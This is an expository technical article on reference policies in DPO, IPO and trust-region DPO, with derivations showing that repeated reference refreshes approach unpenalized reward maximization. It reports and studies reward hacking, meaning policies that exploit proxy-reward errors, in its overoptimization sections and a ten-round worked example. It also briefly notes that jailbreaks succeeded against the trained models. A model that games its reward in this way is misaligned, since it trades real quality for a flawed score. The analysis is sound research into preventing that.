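# Periodically Refreshed Reference Policies in Iterative and Online Preference Optimization

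## Preference optimization and the role of the reference policy

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons between responses so that it produces more of what people prefer. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. Most methods limit how far the model may change by penalizing it for diverging from a second model, called the reference policy. The reference has usually been a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, but some newer methods replace it, during training or between rounds, with a recent copy of the model being trained.

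Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens (words or pieces of words). This distribution over responses is called the policy, π, a term from reinforcement learning. Preference training starts from the original checkpoint, π₀. The reference policy is written π_ref, and in standard training it equals π₀ throughout.

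### From comparisons to a reward

Suppose someone asks a model how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and the model writes two answers. The first recommends blotting the stain and soaking the shirt in cold water. The second recommends using hot water and scrubbing hard. A human labeller prefers the first answer. The prompt, the chosen response y_w (the "winner") and the rejected response y_l (the "loser") make up one preference pair.

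Labellers disagree with one another and make mistakes, so a pair is only noisy evidence about quality. The usual way to handle this is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a hidden score r(x, y), and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

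If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early work in which people compared short video clips of an agent's behaviour, likens the scores to the Elo ratings of chess players. As with Elo ratings, only differences matter, so adding the same constant to the score of every answer about the wine stain would not change the predictions.

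Developers then fit a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Training minimizes −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over the preference pairs, which pushes the score of the chosen response y_w above that of the rejected response y_l. The resulting proxy reward approximates what people want on the kinds of response they compared, but nobody has checked it on other kinds.

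### The penalized objective and its solution

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy to score well on the reward model while staying near the reference. The objective is

maximize over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation runs over responses that π itself produces. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree. At 1 nat, the policy's own responses are typically about 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the reference. The penalty strength β sets the price of each nat. In typical implementations, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the reward arrives once, at the end of the response, while the penalty applies token by token.

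This objective has an exact solution, and most of what follows about moving references depends on it. Fix a prompt and drop x from the notation. Inside the expectation, the reward and the penalty combine into one logarithm:

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = −β log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) )

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution. It only needs dividing by its sum, Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Call the normalized version π⋆:

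π⋆(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆). β log Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal. So the best policy is π⋆, an exponential tilt of the reference that multiplies each probability by exp(r(y)/β) and then renormalizes.

A hypothetical example shows what β does. There are three possible answers about the wine stain, and the reward model has learned from its training data to score compliments too highly.

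| Answer | Proxy reward | Reference | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and correct | 1 | 60% | 44% | 28% | 0.2% |
| Detailed and correct | 2 | 30% | 36% | 38% | 5.2% |
| Padded with compliments | 3 | 10% | 20% | 34% | 94.6% |

At β = 1, the optimal policy is 0.3 nats from the reference and still gives correct, unpadded answers two-thirds of the time. At β = 0.25, it is about 2 nats away, and its answers almost entirely reflect the reward model's error.

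The reference matters as much to this solution as the reward does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, points out that a response with zero probability under the reference stays impossible however high its reward. Language models seldom assign exact zeros, but small probabilities have a similar effect. If the reference makes one response a billion times less likely than another, the unlikely one needs a reward advantage of about 21β for the two to become equally probable. If the reference has already moved towards that response, the reward advantage needed is smaller.

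### Training without a reward model

The formula for π⋆ is hard to use directly, because Z is a sum over every possible text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, got around this by reading the formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π⋆(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same β log Z, so it cancels. What remains is a prediction of human choices in terms of two policies, with no reward model in it. Putting the trainable policy π in place of the unknown optimum, and maximizing the likelihood of the labellers' actual choices, gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

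L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ) ]

Here the expectation is over the preference pairs in the dataset. The quantity β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) serves as an implicit reward, so fitting the policy also fits the reward. In principle, this form loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, if the reference gives every response some probability, any reward function can be written this way after adding a constant for each prompt. These constants do not affect the preferences or the optimal policy.

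The DPO loss uses the reference policy as a baseline. When training begins, π and π_ref are the same model, so both log-ratios are zero and the predicted probability of every recorded choice is 50%. The loss falls as the policy favours y_w over y_l by more than the reference does. Each pair's weight in the gradient also depends on this comparison. Pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly get more weight, and pairs that it ranks correctly by a wide margin get little. Changing the reference therefore changes each pair's loss and gradient, even when the data stay the same.

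DPO's hold on the reference can fail. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, considered a response that beats its rival every time. The Bradley-Terry model can match a 100% win rate only with an infinite reward gap, and an infinite gap overwhelms any finite β. The optimal policy then gives the loser zero probability, whatever the penalty strength. Small datasets make this common, since a response that people would prefer 80% of the time may easily win all of the few comparisons it appears in. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), asks for a fixed margin instead:

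L_IPO = E[ ( log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) − 1/(2β) )² ]

When the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and one is always preferred, DPO drives the preferred response's probability to 100% at every β. IPO stops at 62% for β = 1 and at 99% for β = 0.1.

The influence of the reference is also easy to see in IPO, where the target for the policy's log-ratio is the reference's log-ratio plus a constant, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) observes. Suppose the reference assigns the worse answer 100 times the probability of the better one. At β = 0.1, the constant is just large enough to reverse that order. At β = 0.5, the trained policy still favours the worse answer by about 37 to 1. A second round of training with this policy as the reference would add the constant again.

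### Three purposes of a reference

Papers on preference training give several reasons for the penalty, often in the same sentence. These reasons are worth separating because a moving reference affects them differently.

One purpose of the reference policy is stability. A single update that moves the policy too far can ruin it, so each new policy should stay close to the previous one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) explains that proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm behind much of RLHF, has such a limit built in, separate from the KL penalty towards the fine-tuned model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) draws the same distinction, noting that PPO's implicit penalty refers to a recent policy and controls how fast the policy changes. For stability, then, any nearby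 policy will do as a reference, and a fresh copy may do better than an old one. There is evidence that removing the reference does harm. Another survey of the same title (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which a very small β led models to assign wildly different probabilities to a small set of tokens, and performance collapsed. Those experiments varied the strength of the penalty, so they do not show whether the reference had to be the original checkpoint.

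Another purpose of the KL penalty is to keep the proxy reward accurate. The reward model learned from labellers' comparisons of responses from a particular policy, usually the fine-tuned model. A policy that stays close to that model keeps producing the kind of text the reward model has seen. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, present the penalty as the cheaper of two ways to preserve accuracy, the other being to collect new comparisons from the current policy and retrain the reward model during training. The relevant distance is from the policy that produced the comparisons. The penalty may therefore still serve this purpose if the reference moves and new comparisons are collected from it, but it no longer measures that distance if the reference moves and the reward model stays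 the same. Ackermann and colleagues also note that the penalty slows learning, and that some recent projects have dropped it where a fixed rule can check the answer, as in mathematics. They warn that dropping it with a learned reward model or a language model as judge risks reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in its reward.

The last purpose is to keep the policy near behaviour that people already have reason to trust. Preference data cover a tiny part of what a model might write, and elsewhere the reference supplies the default. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that when responses rarely or never appear in the dataset, there is no evidence on how they perform, so the policy should stay close to the reference "for safety". This argument holds only if the reference is trustworthy, so it depends on which policy serves as the reference, whereas stability requires only a nearby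 one. Developers may trust the original checkpoint because they tested it at length or because it learned from human demonstrations. A copy taken halfway through preference training does not merit the same trust unless someone examines it too. Quantilizers, which sample at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, depend on a similar premise because their guarantees are relative to the costs of that particular base.

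### Overoptimization

When the policy leaves the region where its reward is accurate, the proxy reward usually keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimization. Measuring this requires a stand-in for true quality, called the gold reward. In influential experiments on GPT-3-era models, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. As training against a proxy moved the policy away from its starting point, the gold reward first rose and then fell. Larger proxies and more data delayed or softened the fall. An explicit KL penalty towards the initial policy did not improve the gold reward achieved at a given divergence and acted much like stopping early, though the team cautioned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

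Recent work ties how far a policy can safely move from its reference to the amount of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget in nats. Once K passes the order of log M, further movement brings no improvement and risks a loss. Because this limit is logarithmic, ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more nats. Their proof assumes a base policy that carries no information about the rewards. A reference copied from a partly trained policy does carry such information, so a budget that restarts at each new reference is not the K of their theorem.

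DPO and IPO also overoptimize, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. To counter this, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) proposed trust-region DPO in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, which updates the reference during training. They acknowledge that this relaxes the constraint on divergence from the fine-tuned model, but argue that this is harmless if the results improve. With a fixed reference, a single penalty stabilizes the updates and keeps the policy close to both the reward model's training data and a known model. Updating the reference to follow the policy could change any of these effects.

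## Updating the reference during training: trust-region DPO

Trust-region DPO (TR-DPO) keeps the DPO loss and the preference dataset, and changes only the model used as π_ref. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried two ways of updating that model during training, and applied both to DPO, IPO and a related method called KTO.

### Hard and soft updates

A hard update copies the policy's parameters into the reference every τ training steps. With τ = 512, the first 512 steps are ordinary DPO. The reference is then set to the current policy, so every log-ratio in the loss becomes zero, and training continues as if DPO had just started from that model.

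A soft update happens after every step and moves the reference part of the way:

π_ref ← α · π + (1 − α) · π_ref

The formula is shorthand for averaging the two networks' parameters, not their probabilities. This tends to work when both networks started from the same checkpoint, but would usually produce nonsense if they were unrelated. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary DPO, and α = 1 would copy the policy into the reference at every step. The main experiments used 0.6 and 0.8, which update the reference quickly. At α = 0.6, the original checkpoint's share of the reference falls to 40% after one step and to about 1% after five. If the policy moves steadily in one direction, the reference trails it by about two-thirds of a step.

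The same updates work for any loss that contains a reference. IPO's fixed target margin is 50 nats at the β of 0.01 used for Pythia, and after each hard update the loss targets another 50 nats relative to the new reference. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) compares each response's log-ratio with an average over the policy's own outputs, instead of with the other response in the pair. A hard update sets both the log-ratio and the average to zero. The updates add between 3% and 7% to training time.

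### The vanishing-curvature argument

DPO usually makes both the chosen and rejected responses less likely, although it is meant to make the chosen ones more likely. The documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a widely used implementation, notes that DPO typically widens the gap between the two by suppressing the rejected response. The loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. If both responses became a thousand times less probable, the loss would not change. The lost probability goes to responses outside the dataset, which no labeller has compared. Gorbatovski and colleagues link this shift to overoptimization.

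Their explanation begins with the derivatives of the loss. Let m be a pair's margin, the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The gradient of the pair's loss is −σ(−m)∇m. Differentiating again and averaging over pairs gives the Hessian, the matrix that describes the curvature of the loss:

∇²L = E[ −σ(−m)∇²m + σ(m)σ(−m)∇m∇mᵀ ]

When the policy equals the reference, m is zero and the two factors are 0.5 and 0.25. At m = 3 both are below 0.05, and at m = 6 both are about 0.0025. The loss therefore flattens as the policy learns to separate the pairs. A hard update resets m to zero for every pair, which restores the gradient and the curvature.

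The argument so far is calculus, but the remaining step is what the team labels a hypothesis. If the probabilities of both responses start to fall early in training, the flattening loss makes the fall hard to reverse, and a refresh may let the policy escape. The derivation does not show that the restored gradient points in a better direction. For a single pair, training increases log π(y_w) − log π(y_l), which does not contain the reference. A refresh therefore changes the size of each pair's gradient, and so the balance between pairs, but not the direction of each pair's gradient. It also restores full weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

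The argument is weaker for IPO. Its Hessian has two terms, and the team acknowledges that only one necessarily shrinks as the policy approaches its target. For KTO, they found the Hessian too difficult to derive and relied on experiments.

Other researchers give different reasons for moving the reference. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) also cites saturation, but in a curriculum whose later stages contain preferred responses to which the fixed reference assigns very low probability. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that, in reward-based training, a fixed reference can let the best responses become so rare that learning stalls, and that resets can prevent this. Ackermann and colleagues point out that resets help reinforcement learning on a model's own samples, where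 the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses do not fall together. Stopping that joint decline therefore can't be the only way resets help.

### A toy problem with one preference

Gorbatovski and colleagues observed the leak directly in a problem small enough that they could track every response. A tiny recurrent network with three hidden units chooses one of three actions at each of three steps. They first trained it to imitate three action sequences, then trained it on a single preference between two of them. They ran each method 100 times, with α = 0.6 for soft updates and τ = 8 for hard ones.

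In the toy problem, ordinary DPO and IPO moved probability onto sequences outside the preference pair. With refreshed references, the chosen sequence gained probability and the outside sequences lost it. KTO did not move probability outside the pair with either a fixed or a refreshed reference, so the toy problem offers no evidence about TR-KTO.

The result fits the hypothesis, but a simpler explanation is that the refreshed runs may have moved further along the same path. With only one pair, the reference affects the size of the DPO gradient but not its direction. If the steps are small enough, plain gradient descent should therefore follow the same path with a fixed or refreshed reference, only at different speeds. In real datasets, many pairs compete for the same parameters, so reweighting their gradients can change the path itself.

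### Pythia: better with hard updates than with soft ones

The first language-model experiments used Pythia, a family of open models, at 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. The team trained them on Anthropic-HH, a set of dialogues judged for helpfulness and harmlessness, and Reddit TL;DR, a set of summaries of long posts. On 500 test prompts, GPT-4 compared answers from the model trained with a refreshed reference against answers from the model trained with ordinary DPO. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each version of DPO won, and the rest were ties.

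| Model | Update | Dialogue: refreshed / fixed | Summaries: refreshed / fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B | Soft, α = 0.6 | 42.4 / 32.4 | 46.4 / 41.8 |
| 2.8B | Hard, τ = 512 | 39.8 / 36.8 | 47.4 / 42.0 |
| 6.9B | Soft, α = 0.6 | 35.0 / 40.6 | 40.0 / 47.8 |
| 6.9B | Hard, τ = 512 | 39.6 / 37.4 | 49.4 / 41.0 |
| 12B | Soft, α = 0.6 | 40.0 / 36.0 | 43.8 / 45.0 |
| 12B | Hard, τ = 512 | 39.4 / 34.2 | 42.0 / 45.6 |

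Across DPO, IPO and KTO, hard updates won 15 of 18 such comparisons. Soft updates won 10 of 18, barely distinguishable from chance. The team's headline figures come from hard updates on summarization with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, where the refreshed versions led by 8.4 points for DPO, 14.3 for IPO and 15 for KTO.

Those three gains are hard to explain. The team reports one pass through 73,396 summary comparisons in batches of 128, or about 573 steps. With τ = 512, the reference changes once, with about 60 steps left. The learning rate decays linearly, so by then it should be about an eighth of its peak. It is not obvious how one refresh so late could produce a 15-point lead. Some of the gap may come from variation between training runs, which testing one pair of models on 500 prompts does not measure.

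The statistical support is also weak. At 2.8 billion parameters, the team tried eight values of α and five of τ. Only α = 0.6 and τ = 512 beat DPO significantly on both datasets. Their p-values on summaries were 0.0488 and 0.0491, respectively, with no correction for the number of settings tried.

Other settings did much worse. Refreshing every 64 steps lost to ordinary DPO on dialogue by 51.0% to 29.6%. A soft update with α = 0.8 lost on summaries by 377 comparisons to 95. TR-KTO's results were erratic. It won on dialogue at τ = 512 but lost by 79.0% to 11.8% at τ = 1024, even though a run with τ = 1024 is the same as ordinary KTO for about the first four-fifths of training.

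### Llama-3: larger gains, and a borrowed baseline

The second set of experiments used Llama-3 models with 8 billion parameters. In the "Base" setting, the team fine-tuned the pretrained model on UltraChat conversations and then trained it on preferences from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset. In the "Instruct" setting, they started from Meta's instruction-tuned model. They generated eight responses to each prompt with this model and used a small ranking model to select the best and worst as a preference pair.

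They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The AlpacaEval figures below are length-controlled, meaning they correct for the judge's bias toward longer answers. Each cell lists the win rates with a fixed reference, soft updates (α = 0.8) and hard updates (τ = 32).

| Method | Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
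|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 / 27.3 / 27.7 | 15.9 / 21.3 / 20.2 | 40.3 / 43.5 / 42.8 | 32.6 / 34.7 / 32.4 |
| IPO | 14.4 / 29.5 / 28.1 | 17.8 / 19.4 / 21.1 | 35.6 / 43.6 / 42.6 | 30.5 / 33.8 / 34.5 |
| KTO | 14.2 / 14.7 / 16.5 | 12.5 / 14.9 / 14.3 | 33.1 / 37.9 / 41.3 | 26.4 / 29.2 / 30.9 |

On AlpacaEval 2, refreshing the reference raised DPO's score on the Base model by more than 9 points and roughly doubled IPO's score. DPO gained much less in the Instruct setting, and the hard update did not improve its score on Arena-Hard.

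Two features of the design favour the refreshed methods. The team took the fixed-reference scores from an earlier paper by Meng and colleagues, whose set-up it replicated, so the scores being compared come from separate sets of training runs. The team also swept α and τ on AlpacaEval 2 itself. The settings in the table are the best from that sweep for DPO and IPO, but not for KTO, which reached 20.7% with other values.

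The sweep is also the best evidence for a real effect, because it compares the team's own runs with one another. Training lasted about 478 steps, so τ = 256 allowed only one refresh, and TR-DPO scored 20.3%. Shortening the interval to 128, 64 and 32 steps raised the score to 21.7%, 24.3% and 27.7%, but at τ = 16 it fell to 26.4%. IPO followed the same pattern. A borrowed baseline cannot explain this trend, but the scores still depend on GPT-4's judgement, and the team question whether this kind of automatic evaluation is suitable.

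Refreshing the reference made little difference on MixEval, which tests knowledge, reading and reasoning and relies less on a judge's taste. The Base model averaged 71.2 after DPO and 71.1 and 71.3 after the two refreshed versions. On grade-school mathematics, refreshing lowered DPO's score from 78.0 to 74.2 and 72.0, but raised IPO's from 64.0 to 82.7 and 71.5. Refreshing did not protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. One automated attack succeeded every time against all the models, and the best single template from another succeeded on at least 94% of questions.

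Later comparisons have been less favourable to TR-DPO. Ackermann and colleagues found little gain from it. *TUR-DPO* (2026), which adds uncertainty estimates to DPO, compared a fixed reference with a much slower moving average that keeps 99.5% of the old reference at each update. The moving reference scored 0.4 points higher on each of two tasks and made the model's confidence slightly more accurate.

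### Further from the checkpoint, but better at the same distance

A refreshed reference lets the policy move further from the original checkpoint, and overoptimization usually gets worse with distance. To test whether the extra distance did harm, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models at several values of β and measured each model's KL divergence from the original checkpoint on the dialogue test set. GPT-4 then scored the models' answers to 150 provocative prompts on a 1-to-10 scale for coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness.

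Models trained with fixed and refreshed references did about equally well when they were close to the checkpoint. As they moved further from it, the fixed-reference models began to deteriorate while the refreshed-reference models were still improving. At equal KL, the refreshed-reference models scored higher, and they reached their best scores further from the checkpoint.

This is possible because KL divergence measures how much a policy has changed, not whether the change is an improvement, so a shift toward clearer answers can count the same as a shift toward gibberish. The team compared DPO at β = 0.01 with TR-DPO at β = 0.03, which had ended up equally far from the checkpoint. TR-DPO gave higher probability to both the chosen and the rejected responses in the dataset. This suggests that it had leaked less probability to other text, as the hypothesis predicts, although nobody could inspect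 all of that text. The team concluded that preventing the leak matters more than suppressing rejected answers.

So the evidence suggests that refreshing the reference gives higher quality at a given divergence. It does not show that refreshing keeps a model close to its starting point, and a developer who chose β for the highest score would get a model that is further away. The policy can also move too far to be useful. With soft updates and β = 0.01, the model began repeating words.

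### Whether it is a trust region

The name "trust region" comes from optimization methods that rely on an approximation only within a set distance of the current point. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the best-known example in reinforcement learning, explicitly limits the KL divergence of each update. TR-DPO has no such limit, so between hard updates the policy can move as far as ordinary DPO would take it in the same number of steps. A pair's gradient shrinks once its margin is large, but the loss does not measure the KL divergence from the reference, and it does not change when both responses lose probability by the same factor.

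Refreshing the reference more often does not make training more cautious, unlike shrinking a true trust region. Values of τ below 16 and an α of 0.9 made training and generation unstable. A shorter interval gives the policy less time to move away from each reference, but each refresh restores the full gradient and lets the policy move away again. Nothing limits the total distance the policy moves, because the loss does not account for where the policy was before the latest refresh. "Refreshed-reference DPO" would therefore be a more accurate name than "trust-region DPO".

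### Use in training libraries

TR-DPO is now a standard option in Hugging Face's TRL library. It is off by default and is turned on with the `sync_ref_model` setting. With the default values, it then moves the reference 60% of the way to the policy every 512 steps. This combines the soft update's α (0.6) with the hard update's τ (512), a mixture that Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test. In a run as short as their Llama-3 experiments, these defaults would never update the reference. EasyDeL, another training library, also leaves the option off by default, but once turned on, it moves the reference 90% of the way every 64 steps.

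When the reference is fixed, developers often compute its probabilities for the whole dataset once and then remove it from memory. They can't do this if the reference is updated during training, because it has to stay loaded. TRL does not allow developers to combine precomputed reference probabilities with reference updates.

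## Why repeated small steps approach unregularized reward maximization

How far TR-DPO moves a policy from the original checkpoint depends on the data, the optimizer and the schedule. For an idealized version of the procedure, we can calculate the effect exactly. There, each refresh weakens the penalty for moving away from that checkpoint, and the penalty approaches zero as the number of refreshes grows.

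### The formula for k rounds

Suppose that every round finds the exact optimum of the penalized objective, that this optimum becomes the next reference, and that the reward r and the penalty strength β never change. Write π_k for the policy after k rounds. The first round produces an exponential tilt of the original checkpoint:

π₁(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z₁

The second round applies the same tilt to π₁:

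π₂(y) = π₁(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z₂ = π₀(y) · exp(2r(y)/β) / (Z₁Z₂)

The exponents add. The normalizers Z₁ and Z₂ are the same for every response, so they do not affect how probable one response is relative to another. Each further round adds another r/β to the exponent, so by induction

π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β)

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one". A single round from π₀ with penalty strength β/k has exactly this solution. Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore end at the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. Ackermann and colleagues derive the equivalence in this way for reinforcement learning with a periodically reset reference.

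To see what happens as k grows, compare two responses, a and b:

π_k(a)/π_k(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) · exp( k · (r(a) − r(b))/β )

If a has the higher reward, the exponential eventually outweighs any finite advantage b had under the checkpoint. In the limit, all the probability goes to the highest-reward responses that π₀ can produce, as it would if the reward were maximized with no penalty. The checkpoint affects this limit in only two ways. Responses to which it gave zero probability stay at zero, and responses that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the limit is the checkpoint's own distribution restricted to correct answers.

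*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) treats the choice of reference policy as a way to control the level of regularization. Keeping the initial policy as the reference optimizes the KL-regularized objective. Replacing it with the latest policy after every iteration limits each update but lets the policy move away from the initial policy over time, so this method optimizes the reward alone.

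### Three responses over ten rounds

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and β = 1. The checkpoint assigns a probability of 90% to an ordinary response, 9.9% to a good one and 0.1% to a third. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, respectively. The third response scores 2 because of an error in the reward model and is no better than the ordinary one.

| Rounds | Equivalent β in one round | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Average proxy reward |
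|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 76% | 23% | 0.6% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 27% | 60% | 12% | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2% | 39% | 59% | 1.56 |
| 10 | 0.1 | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 2.00 |

The proxy reward rises in every round. The share of good responses, which here measures true quality, rises from 10% to 60% and then collapses. The policy overoptimizes the proxy even though the optimizer is perfect and β would have been harmless in a single round. No round moves the policy more than 0.19 nats from its reference, but after ten rounds it is 6.9 nats from the checkpoint.

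The exploit is easy to miss in the early rounds because it starts at 0.1%, and the good response picks up most of the probability that the ordinary one loses. But the ratio of the exploit's probability to the good response's grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, every round. The exploit starts 99 times less likely than the good response and overtakes it in the fifth round. A response gains share only while its reward is above roughly the policy's current average. By the fourth round that average has passed 1, the good response's reward, so the good response is no longer gaining share.

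The same result would be desirable if the score of 2 were accurate, because ten rounds would then have found an excellent response that the checkpoint produced once in a thousand attempts. The formula gives the same result whether or not the score is accurate, because it contains only the proxy reward.

### Counting the same evidence k times

The exponential tilt has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, and the trained policy as the posterior, which is proportional to the product of the other two. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) similarly describes KL-regularized training as fitting the policy to a reward-tilted target, and cites Korbak and colleagues (2022) for the details.

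In Bayesian statistics, the posterior from one update can serve as the prior for the next, provided that the next update uses new evidence. Refreshing the reference while keeping the same reward breaks that condition, because round two starts from a policy that already reflects the reward model's scores and applies the same scores again. After k rounds, the policy is as concentrated as if k independent sources had given those scores.

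In the example, the checkpoint makes the exploit 900 times less likely than the ordinary response. One round multiplies the exploit's relative odds by e², or about 7.4, which is too little to matter. Five rounds multiply them by about 22,000, which makes the exploit the more likely response. Five reward models with unrelated errors might justify a shift this large, since they would be unlikely to make the same mistake, but using one reward model five times repeats its mistake in every round.

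The analogy is limited because a real likelihood comes from a statistical model of how the evidence arose, whereas developers usually choose β because it works well. Even the first round may therefore not weigh the evidence correctly. But if it does, further rounds must overshoot. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* gives a case in which the first round is correct by construction. The reward is a correction to the reference's log-probabilities, positive for outputs that the reference makes too rare and negative for those it makes too common, so one exact round produces the desired distribution. If the reference produces a response 10% of the time and the desired rate is 50%, one round raises the rate to 50%, and a second round with the same reward raises it to 90%.

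### Changing rewards, soft updates and IPO

If the reward changes between rounds, the tilts still add. With reward r_t in round t, the policy after N rounds is

π_N(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( (r₁(y) + … + r_N(y))/β )

Running N rounds with penalty strength β, each using the previous round's policy as its reference, is equivalent to running one round on the average of the N rewards with penalty strength β/N. Averaging partly cancels reward errors that differ from round to round, but an error common to all the rewards remains at full size, and the weaker penalty increases its effect on the policy.

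*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* derives the sum for a model that answers questions about images, trained on easy, medium and hard preference pairs in turn. The reference is replaced after each stage, which the paper presents as a way to prevent KL from accumulating across stages. Each reset returns the KL measured by the loss to zero, but the paper's formula shows that the tilt away from the original model keeps growing. That growth may have been useful here, since the three stages supplied different data. On one benchmark, the share of the smallest model's responses that contained hallucinated objects fell from 56% to 29% after the first stage, 26% after the second and 21% after the third.

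Soft updates slow the accumulation without stopping it. If the policy and reference networks are close, averaging their parameters roughly averages their log-probabilities. Suppose the policy solves each round exactly, so that its log-probabilities exceed the reference's by r/β plus a constant. Moving the reference a fraction α of the way then gives

log π_ref(new) = (1 − α) · log π_ref + α · (log π_ref + r/β) + constant = log π_ref + α · r/β + constant

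If the policy has converged, each soft update adds α · r/β, so five updates at α = 0.6 move the reference as far as three hard ones. TR-DPO makes its soft updates long before the policy converges, so each one adds much less, but a run contains hundreds of them.

The same kind of drift has come up in image generation. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that moving the reference towards the current model too aggressively allows drift from round to round, which can amplify reward hacking. Their method keeps the moving reference but adds a KL penalty towards the fixed pretrained model.

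IPO's finite target margin accumulates too, because it is relative to the current reference. If y_w always beats y_l, each exactly solved round raises log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) by 1/(2β), and after k hard updates

log(π_k(y_w)/π_k(y_l)) = log(π₀(y_w)/π₀(y_l)) + k/(2β)

For two responses that start out equally likely, refreshing the reference after each round at β = 1 raises the preferred response's probability to 62% after one round, 73% after two, 92% after five and 99.3% after ten. A single round at β = 0.1 also gives 99.3%, consistent with the β/k equivalence.

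Weak preferences accumulate in the same way. If labellers prefer y_w with probability p, minimizing the IPO loss adds a margin of (2p − 1)/(2β) each round. At β = 0.1, a preference of 51% to 49% adds only 0.1 nats, which raises the policy's probability of choosing y_w over the alternative from 50% to 52.5%. Fifty rounds would raise it to 99.3%.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

Real training never solves a round exactly. If each round achieves a fraction f of the full tilt r/β, the total tilt after k rounds is f · k · r/β, so a hundred rounds at f = 0.1 match ten exact rounds. Incomplete rounds therefore slow the approach to the limit but do not change it.

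Very short rounds also approach unregularized reward maximization, and they remove the penalty more directly than solving each round to the end does. KL divergence is at its minimum when the policy equals the reference, so its gradient there is zero. If the reference were refreshed after every gradient step, a KL-penalized policy would receive exactly the same updates as an unpenalized one, whatever the value of β. With a few steps between refreshes, the penalty has only a weak effect.

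Training also makes errors that have nothing to do with stopping early, since a network adjusts many responses at once and gets some of them wrong. Let e_t(y) be the error in the log-probability of y that round t introduces. Then

log π_k(y) = log π₀(y) + k · r(y)/β + e₁(y) + … + e_k(y) + constant

With a fixed reference, further training on the same objective can correct an earlier error, but a refresh builds the error into the next reference, and the next round penalizes the policy for undoing it. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that incomplete solutions add drift to the sequence of policies that exact solutions would produce. Unrelated errors tend to partly cancel, but an error that recurs in every round grows as fast as the reward term.

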